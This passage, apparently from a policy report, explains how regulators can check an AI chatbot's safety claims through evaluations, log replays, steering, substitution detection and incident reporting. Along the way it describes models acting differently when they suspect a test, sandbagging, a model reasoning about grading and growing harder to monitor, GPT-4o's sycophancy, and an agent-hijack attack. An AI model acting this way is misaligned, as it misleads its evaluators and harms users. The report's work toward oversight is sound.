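The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the model's reasoning but not its task. Hobbhahn describes how, when Apollo and OpenAI deleted mentions of testing from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, covert misbehaviour increased. Misbehaviour decreased when they inserted such mentions into reasoning that had none. The effect was statistically clear, but the model didn't switch completely from one behaviour to the other.

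Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, but telling the models that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2%. The models may therefore have become more careful because the added statement made the request seem more serious, rather than because they thought they were being graded.

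The kind of test a model suspects can also affect its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator who counts both as "awareness" could see no overall effect because the two effects partly cancel out.

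### Failing on purpose

In tests of dangerous abilities, a model may deliberately do worse than it can. If a model could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those, it will score 30%, and the evaluators may conclude that it needs weaker safeguards than it does.

Apollo Research found evidence of such sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and reported low rates for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that model's system card, OpenAI partly addresses the problem by counting open refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do. This doesn't help when a model gives a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

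Sandbagging matters much less for the hypothetical chatbot, because the regulator wants to know what the chatbot does, not the most it could do. If the chatbot gave worse answers in tests than in real use, its provider would have good reason to say so.

### More realistic scenarios

Evaluators can try to make a test indistinguishable from ordinary use. For its sabotage tests, AISI inspected the requests Claude Code sends to work out its system prompt and tools, then copied them. It ran ordinary programming tasks through this setup and asked models to tell the results from its own staff's real sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

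AISI's setup made the sabotage tests look more natural than the standard version of Petri did, but every model that compared them with real sessions could still tell the difference. Few real users ask a model to retrain its own replacement, so the task itself is suspicious however realistic the surroundings are. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is.

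People disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots every day, so a test that includes such a disclosure is plausible. The chatbot's evaluators can therefore concentrate on making the wording, account history and timing realistic. They can do this with black-box access, though they need some real conversations for comparison.

An accurate scenario may not be convincing. Hobbhahn recalls a test involving a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model did not accept that models called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to change the whole setup to one the model would treat as plausible.

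Repeated adjustment can also mislead evaluators. Petri can rewind a conversation after the model mentions a test and try a different approach. If evaluators count only the last attempt, test awareness will look rarer than it was, so AISI also reported how often it occurred on any attempt. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could make awareness less visible without making it less common.

### Tests built from real conversations

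Evaluators can test a model on messages from real users instead of imitations. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, and an automated judge scores it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses this method before releases.

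Replaying real conversations greatly reduces the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models can sometimes detect that they didn't write the earlier text. Replays might therefore be easier to recognise at that stage, when developers most need them.

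Williams and colleagues also checked whether the replays predict behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. OpenAI reports that, across three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay software differed from the live product, a difference OpenAI expects to fix.

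Simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as using the replays. But the replays were more accurate for large changes in behaviour, which regulators most need to be warned about. In the 11 categories where behaviour changed by at least half, the replays had a smaller error in 8.

A random sample of all the chatbot's conversations would contain far too few unsafe answers. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contained a disclosure, and 1 in 1,000 of those got an unsafe answer, there would be one unsafe answer per million conversations. OpenAI says its approach can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The evaluators would first have to find several thousand conversations with disclosures and replay only those. They would also need to replay more than one reply per conversation, because the provider's claim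 is about whole conversations.

OpenAI excludes temporary chats and chats from users who don't let it use their data to improve its models. People who want to discuss suicide may be especially likely to choose those settings, so the regulator should ask for the chatbot's equivalent conversations. If the regulator only wants to check the version already in use, clinicians can score the replies that users received, so there is no test for the model to recognise.

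Evaluators without access to logs can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 chats from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, across categories including self-harm and mental health. The estimates were much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. A threefold error is tolerable for ranking models, but it means that a measured rate of 0.6 in 1,000 could reflect a true rate from 0.2 to 1.8 in 1,000, so the measurement can't confirm or rule out a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000.

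### Reading the model's reasoning

Evaluators who can read a model's full reasoning can count how often it mentions a test and compare its behaviour with and without such mentions. This can reveal that a good result is ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could cheat by taking a second answer hidden in the test software. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in most runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in at least half of the runs, Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded.

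Astra also didn't cheat in the remaining runs, which counts in its favour, but it may have recognised the test without mentioning it. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on awareness.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than Sol's, though much of the evidence came from tests designed to provoke hard-to-monitor reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, describes significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words.

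Evaluators can estimate how much a model's reasoning leaves out by studying a model trained to behave in a known way during tests. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a short project at AISI, used models that other researchers had trained to believe they should add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to their code during evaluations. If such a model adds extra type hints but its reasoning never mentions a test, it has probably recognised one without saying so. This method measures the gap in specially trained models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in the products people use.

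### Examining and altering the model's internals

Evaluators with white-box access can look in a model's activations for awareness that it is being tested. Heidari and her colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. Heidari's team averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". Evaluators can then add or subtract this direction while the model writes, which is called steering. If a model starts to misbehave when steered away from suspecting a test, its good behaviour probably depended on the suspicion.

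When Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to Hobbhahn. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card that describes modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere.

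Anthropic offers another explanation for those increases. Opus 4.6's reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, and the same reasoning might occur with real users. If so, steering would remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the steered result would overstate how dangerous the model is.

Steering can also damage a model. One that Heidari and her colleagues studied returned empty replies at some steering strengths. A direction that researchers find by comparing prompts may partly represent the prompts' format. The best check so far used a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made this model behave in a test as it did with users, but nobody knows the right answer in advance for a commercial model.

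A regulator would need the provider to run these experiments or let evaluators run them on its servers. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes looking for awareness in the model's output probabilities instead, which requires only grey-box access.

### Whether the effect is small for ordinary harms

Some researchers think evaluation awareness matters little in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. There is also good reason to expect a small effect for the chatbot. The strongest results come from tests for scheming, where a model has something to hide. A chatbot that misses a veiled hint about suicide has usually made a mistake, and awareness of the test won't help it notice the hint.

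*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, however, cites work by AISI and the company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Even a modest effect could change the verdict on the chatbot. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, the warning about a grader cut harmful compliance by about a quarter. The same reduction would turn a true rate of 1.2 in 1,000 into a measured rate of 0.9, but it wouldn't change the verdict if the true rate were 0.3.

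The regulator could run an experiment to find out whether the chatbot answers differently when it is being tested. Evaluators would give the chatbot the same real disclosures in four versions: unchanged, with a sentence saying that a grader will assess the reply, with a sentence saying that the user is real, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Clinicians would score the replies without knowing which version produced them. The irrelevant sentence would show whether adding any sentence changes the answers. The sentence about a real user would show whether the chatbot is responding to testing specifically or to any hint that the conversation is serious.

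The experiment would need about 23,500 independent conversations in each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000. The evaluators could start with a milder and more common fault, such as not asking whether the user is in immediate danger, because distinguishing 2% from 4% takes only about 1,100 conversations per version.

If telling the chatbot that it is being graded doesn't change how often it gives unsafe answers, an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is unlikely to change this either. If telling it makes unsafe answers rarer, the regulator should base its verdict on real conversations and use invented ones mainly to look for faults.

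## Checking the deployed version and monitoring it in use

Suppose the evaluators conclude that the September version of the chatbot meets the 1-in-1,000 rate. The regulator can rely on this conclusion only if the provider was serving that version to the public, and only until the provider changes it.

Providers often change a deployed system without telling anyone, and sometimes they don't know about the change themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a regulator had asked Anthropic during those weeks whether its service had changed, Anthropic might have unknowingly given a wrong answer.

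### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can check which model a service is running by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this.

The auditor first chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from both the trusted copy and the public service. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a short piece of Wikipedia text for the model to continue, and collected about 10 answers per prompt from each source.

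Next, the auditor measures how similar the answers are. In the version of the test that worked best, the auditor counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. The auditor does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic is the average similarity for trusted-copy pairs, plus the average for service pairs, minus twice the average for mixed pairs. Suppose that, on average, trusted-copy pairs match at 30% of positions, service pairs at 34%, and mixed pairs at 28%. The statistic is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If one model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to 0.

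Even two samples from the same model differ by chance, so the auditor needs a threshold. To set it, the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the trusted copy and calculates the statistic for each pair. If only 1% of these values exceed 0.02, the auditor can use 0.02 as the threshold and expect to accuse an honest service in 1% of tests. A value of 0.08 would then count as a difference.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where software sends requests) that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine companies tested and whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection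 and released their code, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the tests.

A difference doesn't mean that a service is worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested, so it doesn't prove that a service is faithful. A change to the chatbot's self-harm filter, for example, would probably not change how it continues Wikipedia articles, so the regulator should include disclosures of suicidal thoughts among the prompts.

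The regulator also has no published weights to compare against. It can instead compare the answers ordinary accounts receive later with those its evaluators collected in September. If the evaluators tested the chatbot through a special connection, they should make the first comparison on the day of the test, to check that the public was getting the same system.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

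A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and even a small share can raise the overall rate of unsafe answers considerably. If 90% of disclosures go to a model that answers unsafely 0.5 times in 1,000, and 10% go to the cheaper one, which does so 10 times in 1,000, the overall rate is 1.45 in 1,000 and the provider's claim is false.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to catch providers that mix models in this way. But *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that both this test and the one from 2024 perform poorly once an auditor allows for legitimate differences between services. Providers choose their own temperature, add default system prompts and penalise repetition, usually without documenting these choices. When the researchers raised the thresholds enough to allow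 for them, neither test detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

Their own method scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Changing the advertised model's settings tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model writes some answers that stand out. The method adjusts for the shared shift and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, which was an earlier release of the same model.

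This approach requires the weights of the advertised model, so for the chatbot, an evaluator would have to run the calculation on the provider's servers. It also tests whether the provider is serving the model it sells, which is a customer's concern. The regulator is concerned with whether the chatbot is dangerous, and a new system prompt may make it so even if the change is an honest business decision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) has the same limitation. Its test flagged a different underlying model in 78% of runs and a small change of temperature in only 8%, which its researchers count as a success.

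### Monitoring for silent changes

The regulator could repeat a comparison of answers every week, but an unannounced change might do harm within hours. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check far more often. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

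Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The researchers set a strict threshold for flagging a change, but without the providers' confirmation, nobody knows how many of the suspected changes were real. A regulator with the power to demand information could have found out by asking the providers.

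Most services don't report probabilities; only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. The later method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, as in the Feynman experiment, where a model chose between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". A tiny change to the model can break such a tie. The software finds these prompts by sending each of many random inputs three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. It then checks from time to time whether the mix of answers has shifted, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

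Chatbot apps rarely let users set the temperature, so the regulator would have to require the provider to offer a connection that does, with the same system prompt and filters as the public product. The provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from an old copy of the model, so evaluators should repeat some comparisons through ordinary accounts.

Continuous monitoring already exists. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a public website that compares endpoints with a baseline every few hours. An alarm from such a system shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether users are worse off. It gives the regulator a reason to question the provider and seek a new round of safety tests.

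### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Statistical tests can only make substitution likely or unlikely. Stronger evidence would tie each answer to a particular model.

Secure enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments, can let an outsider check what software is running inside them without visiting the site. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the chip can measure the software loaded into the enclave and sign a report of the measurement, a process known as remote attestation. To rely on the report, the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

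In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), evaluators run their tests inside such an environment, which publishes the score with a digital fingerprint of the model. Users later receive a signed record with every answer, linking it to the model that earned the score. In the prototype, running a small Llama model this way cost 21.7 times as much as running it on an ordinary graphics processor, mostly because the prototype used CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics hardware to reduce the overhead to about five times.

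A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but it takes much longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 130-token answer would take about four days. Newer methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds where an older one took 388 seconds, although its proofs are larger.

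*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) may describe the most relevant design for a regulator, because the provider would commit to its hidden system prompt and settings as well as its weights. After the chatbot answered, software would check a random sample of the calculation in the background. But at the check's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. A stricter check takes more computation, and producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds. Song, an independent researcher, has published the work only as a preprint.

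The current version also doesn't cover separate classifiers, so the proof would not include the chatbot's self-harm filter. Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider ran the system it had committed to. A regulator that wants evidence this year should combine outside comparisons with a complete change log, and let auditors check the log against the alarms.

### Which changes should void a finding

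Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine occasional deep reviews, reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated checks. They don't list such changes for a chatbot, but a regulator could start with this list.

| Change | Effect on the September finding |
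|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Void; evaluators repeat the full test |
| A new system prompt, self-harm filter or memory feature | Void for conversations about suicide; evaluators repeat those tests |
| A new age group, language or voice mode | Does not cover the new users or mode |
| New servers, or a compressed copy of the model | Suspended until a comparison of answers finds no difference |
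| An alarm that the provider can't explain | Suspended until evaluators retest a sample |
| A new price or colour scheme | None |

If the provider changes its prompt or filters 140 times a year, it makes a change every two or three days, which is too often for evaluators to run thousands of conversations each time. They could run the same few hundred conversations after each change, and the full test every quarter or after a major change. The smaller test would reveal a broken filter, but not a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

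The regulator should write the list of changes that count as major and apply it before the provider releases a change. A provider that classifies its own changes has an incentive to call them minor. It may also be mistaken, because changes that look harmless separately can do damage together.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI made this mistake in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its own account, quoted in Willison (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

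*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, explains that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. It also reports that users liked the new model in A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others get the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style without specifically mentioning sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model.

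OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to 25 April. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. BBC News reported that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied that it was proud of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model endorsing harmful statements.

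Users noticed quickly and posted examples online. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used the updated model during those few days.

Public complaints worked because the fault was obvious and affected ordinary conversations. They would work much less well for the chatbot. If it started giving unsafe answers in 3 of every 1,000 disclosures instead of 1, most users would never see one, and those who did might be in no state to complain. A person in despair may welcome an unsafe answer that agrees with them, and might even give it a thumbs-up, so a regulator shouldn't accept user satisfaction as evidence of safety.

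The episode also shows a limit of version checks. An outside monitor could have detected on the first day that GPT-4o had changed, but OpenAI had already announced the update. There was no test for the behaviour that had become worse. Evaluators should therefore read some real conversations without a checklist, and the regulator should ask what made testers uneasy even when the scores are good.

### Sources of evidence on real use

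| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | How often real conversations go wrong | The company controls them, and they hold very private material |
| Privacy-preserving analysis | Broad patterns across many users | Outsiders can't score individual answers, and rare failures may disappear |
| User reports | Faults that nobody thought to test | They can't give a rate |
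| Donated conversations | Real use, without the company's help | Donors may differ from other users |
| Outside test accounts | What the product does today | The users are invented |

Evaluators can establish whether the provider's claim is true only from the logs, but they can use the other sources to check the logs. Suppose they hold one conversation from each of 200 ordinary accounts, include a disclosure in every conversation, and then look for these conversations in the provider's logs. If all 200 are there, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the logs leave out less than about 1.5% of similar conversations. They can also see how many the provider's classifier flagged. If it flagged 180, it misses roughly one in ten disclosures of the kind the evaluators wrote. Evaluators can do the same check with conversations donated by real users.

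A conversation about suicide is about as private as a medical record, and removing names may not be enough to protect the user. Someone who mentions a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce may be easy to identify. Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem with a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. A regulator could use it to learn that conversations about loneliness doubled in a month, but not whether five answers out of 5,000 were unsafe, because the system hides groups that small.

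Someone has to read the chatbot's real conversations. To limit the intrusion, the regulator can have clinicians read them on the provider's machines, keep only the clinicians' scores, and delete any copies after a fixed period. It could also ask users for consent, but those with the most sensitive conversations may be the ones who refuse, so the sample would no longer represent everyone.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is useful because no outsider could have produced it, but it is hard to check because the classifier behind it produces false alarms. If the true share were 0.05%, a classifier that caught every case and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users would also produce an estimate of 0.15%.

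To verify the figure, an outsider would need OpenAI's definition of an explicit indicator, the classifier's error rates, and a list of the conversations the count left out. Clinicians would also need a random sample of users, including users the classifier had not flagged. If the figure is right, a sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 with such conversations, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.25%. That check would be crude, and clinicians would have to read a week of conversations from all 10,000 users. It would be better to sample heavily from the conversations the classifier scored just below its threshold, where most of its misses should be, and lightly from the rest.

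The estimate concerns what users say. It would not establish how often ChatGPT answers them badly, even if it were exactly right.

### How much work monitoring takes

Suppose the invented provider's classifier finds 5,000 relevant conversations a day, and the chatbot answers unsafely in 1 in 1,000 of them, or 5 a day. An automated judge with 90% sensitivity catches 4 or 5 of these. With 98% specificity, it also flags 2% of the 4,995 safe conversations, or about 100. Clinicians therefore receive about 105 flagged conversations a day, of which 4 or 5 are unsafe. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours.

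As in the tests, oversight bodies can learn little from the number of flags alone. If the rate of unsafe answers doubled, there would be only 4 or 5 more flags a day, and the daily total often varies by 10 by chance.

Counting confirmed cases works better, but one day is too short a period. If the regulator raised an alarm whenever clinicians confirmed at least 10 unsafe conversations in a day, it would raise a false alarm on about 2% of days but detect a doubled rate on only 41% of days. Over a week, clinicians would expect to confirm about 32 cases at the claimed rate and 63 at double that rate. An alarm at 45 cases a week would almost always detect the doubling within the week, with false alarms in only 1 or 2 weeks out of 100.

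The weekly count shouldn't be the only alarm, because a serious fault could stay in place for a week before anyone notices. If somebody accidentally switches off the self-harm filter, running a few dozen test conversations every hour can reveal it the same day. None of these checks covers disclosures that the provider's classifier misses. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure and the classifier misses a tenth of them, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations to find one. Using the planted conversations to estimate how many the classifier misses takes much less work.

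### Testing Grok from outside

Outsiders can sometimes measure a deployed system without the company's help. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January.

Because Grok posted its images publicly, researchers could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that around 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, but an estimate half as large would still have justified an investigation. The count didn't include images that people created privately.

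X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters then had nine reporters upload clothed photographs of themselves and one another and ask for sexualised versions. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second later that month, often after the reporters said the person in the picture did not consent. The new limits had reduced what Grok posted publicly, but the reporters could still get such images from the chatbot itself.

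These tests show that the safeguards didn't reliably stop such requests from succeeding. They don't estimate how often ordinary users make them or succeed with them, because the reporters chose the wording. The tests are also a reason to check a fix everywhere users can reach the model. If the invented provider repaired its filter in the phone app, the evaluators should also try the website, the voice mode and any other company's product that uses the same chatbot.

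Outsiders could not repeat the public count for conversations about suicide, because those conversations are private. They can use only test accounts and conversations that users donate, unless a law gives them more access.

**Legal protection.** Outside testers also take legal risks. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on the platform, and a judge dismissed the case the following year. A small research group may not be able to afford to defend such a case, even if it would win. The law can also forbid the test itself. The Reuters reporters could consent to the use of their own photographs, but asking a model to make child abuse images is illegal, even as a test, unless the law provides an exception. The British government proposed one for authorised testers in November 2025.

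Brundage and colleagues add that the safe harbours they propose should not leave injured people without anyone to sue. For the chatbot, a safe harbour could let registered researchers pose as distressed users, as long as they kept other people's data out of the test and told the provider about serious faults. It should also stop the provider from closing the researchers' accounts in retaliation.

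### Reporting incidents

Monitoring helps the public only if the company has to tell somebody what it finds. California's SB 53 requires this, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". These are stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception doesn't count if an evaluation was designed to provoke it.

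The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, and a month of unsafe answers to suicidal users probably wouldn't either. Even if a user died, reporting would be required only if the death resulted from one of the listed causes, and a badly worded reply is not a loss of control as the law defines it.

The EU defines a serious incident more widely. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health that the system directly or indirectly led to. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, with 10 days for a death.

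These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident and has reason to think its model was involved. A chatbot provider usually sees only that a user stopped writing. If the user died, the company may learn of it months later from a lawyer or a journalist, or may never learn of it. A reporting duty that depends on proven harm will therefore miss many of the cases it was meant to cover.

Notification can also be slow. After an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare files, months passed before anyone told the government. Until then, officials could not check what the agent had read, warn anyone affected or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Australia's proposed duty to report incidents quickly would address this if the deadline starts when a company first has reason to suspect unauthorised access. If it starts only when the company finishes investigating, a slow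 investigation would delay the report.

For the chatbot, the regulator could require reports of failed safeguards as well as harm to users. The provider would have to notify the regulator within a day if the self-harm filter stopped working, if clinicians confirmed 45 or more unsafe conversations in a week, or if it discovered that its logs were missing conversations. The provider could send a short first report and add the causes later. The regulator would then know to suspend the September finding before anyone had established whether a user had been harmed.

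## Staff, money and computing

A regulator that orders a provider to report a broken filter within a day needs staff who can judge whether an earlier finding about the chatbot still holds and retest the chatbot if it doesn't. Few regulators employ such people. Recruiting and paying them is the main expense in testing a chatbot, since the computing costs very little.

### The skills the work needs

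Most regulators and audit firms already have lawyers and investigators. They usually have to recruit or borrow at least some of the rest.

| Skill | Task in the chatbot case | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineering | Connect the test harness to the product and notice if the judge scores blank replies as safe | Very few regulators or audit firms |
| Statistics | Decide how many conversations to run and calculate the margin of error | Many, though their statisticians mostly sample records |
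| Subject expertise | Define "unsafe" and score the answers | Health regulators; others have to hire clinicians |
| Security | Protect the logs and keep the test accounts secret | Large audit firms, though few of their staff have attacked an AI agent |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | None, unless the regulator wants to look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests | AI companies, universities and a few specialist evaluators |
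| Law | Demand the logs and deal with privacy objections | Regulators and audit firms |
| Investigation | Interview staff and trace the 1-in-1,000 figure back to the logs | Regulators and audit firms |

Public bodies that examine products themselves employ many more specialists than those that supervise private auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly. The share is at most 20% in the US office that oversees credit-rating agencies.

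Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. This makes sense for an audit of a whole company. But a regulator can count unsafe answers without staff who could design a training run, though it needs clinicians, whom the development team may not have.

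Specialists from different fields also have to work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team, which included experts in cybersecurity and in AI agents, found two new flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A tester who knew only conventional security might have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

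### What existing bodies have

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-resourced public testing body. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury doesn't say how many years this covers, so it can't be added to the annual figure.

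The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) funding works out at up to £660,000 a year for each technical employee. Salaries account for only a fraction of this. The institute's 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000. The rest of the funding has to cover policy and operations staff, research grants and everything else the institute does. A government that budgeted only for evaluators' salaries would therefore badly underestimate the cost.

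CAISI appears to have far less money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its budget at $10 million a year. That would pay about 55 deep-learning engineers the average American salary for the job, with nothing left for computing, offices or pensions. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job.

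A single donation to a private evaluator can exceed CAISI's reported annual budget. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million that donors gave to a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR can spend its share over several years, so the amount isn't directly comparable to CAISI's annual budget.

Goodfire is the commercial company that will help OpenAI monitor its training runs. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The sale would have made OpenAI the owner of one of the four groups it now presents as independent assessors. A regulator that relies on a commercial evaluator should plan for the possibility that a developer will buy that evaluator.

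Adding up the staff of all these organisations would overstate their total capacity, because they share people. METR partners with AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. It also has six people at Anthropic and has agreed to assess a training run at OpenAI. If several of these clients had emergencies in the same week, METR might have to choose between them.

### Comparing them with an older inspectorate

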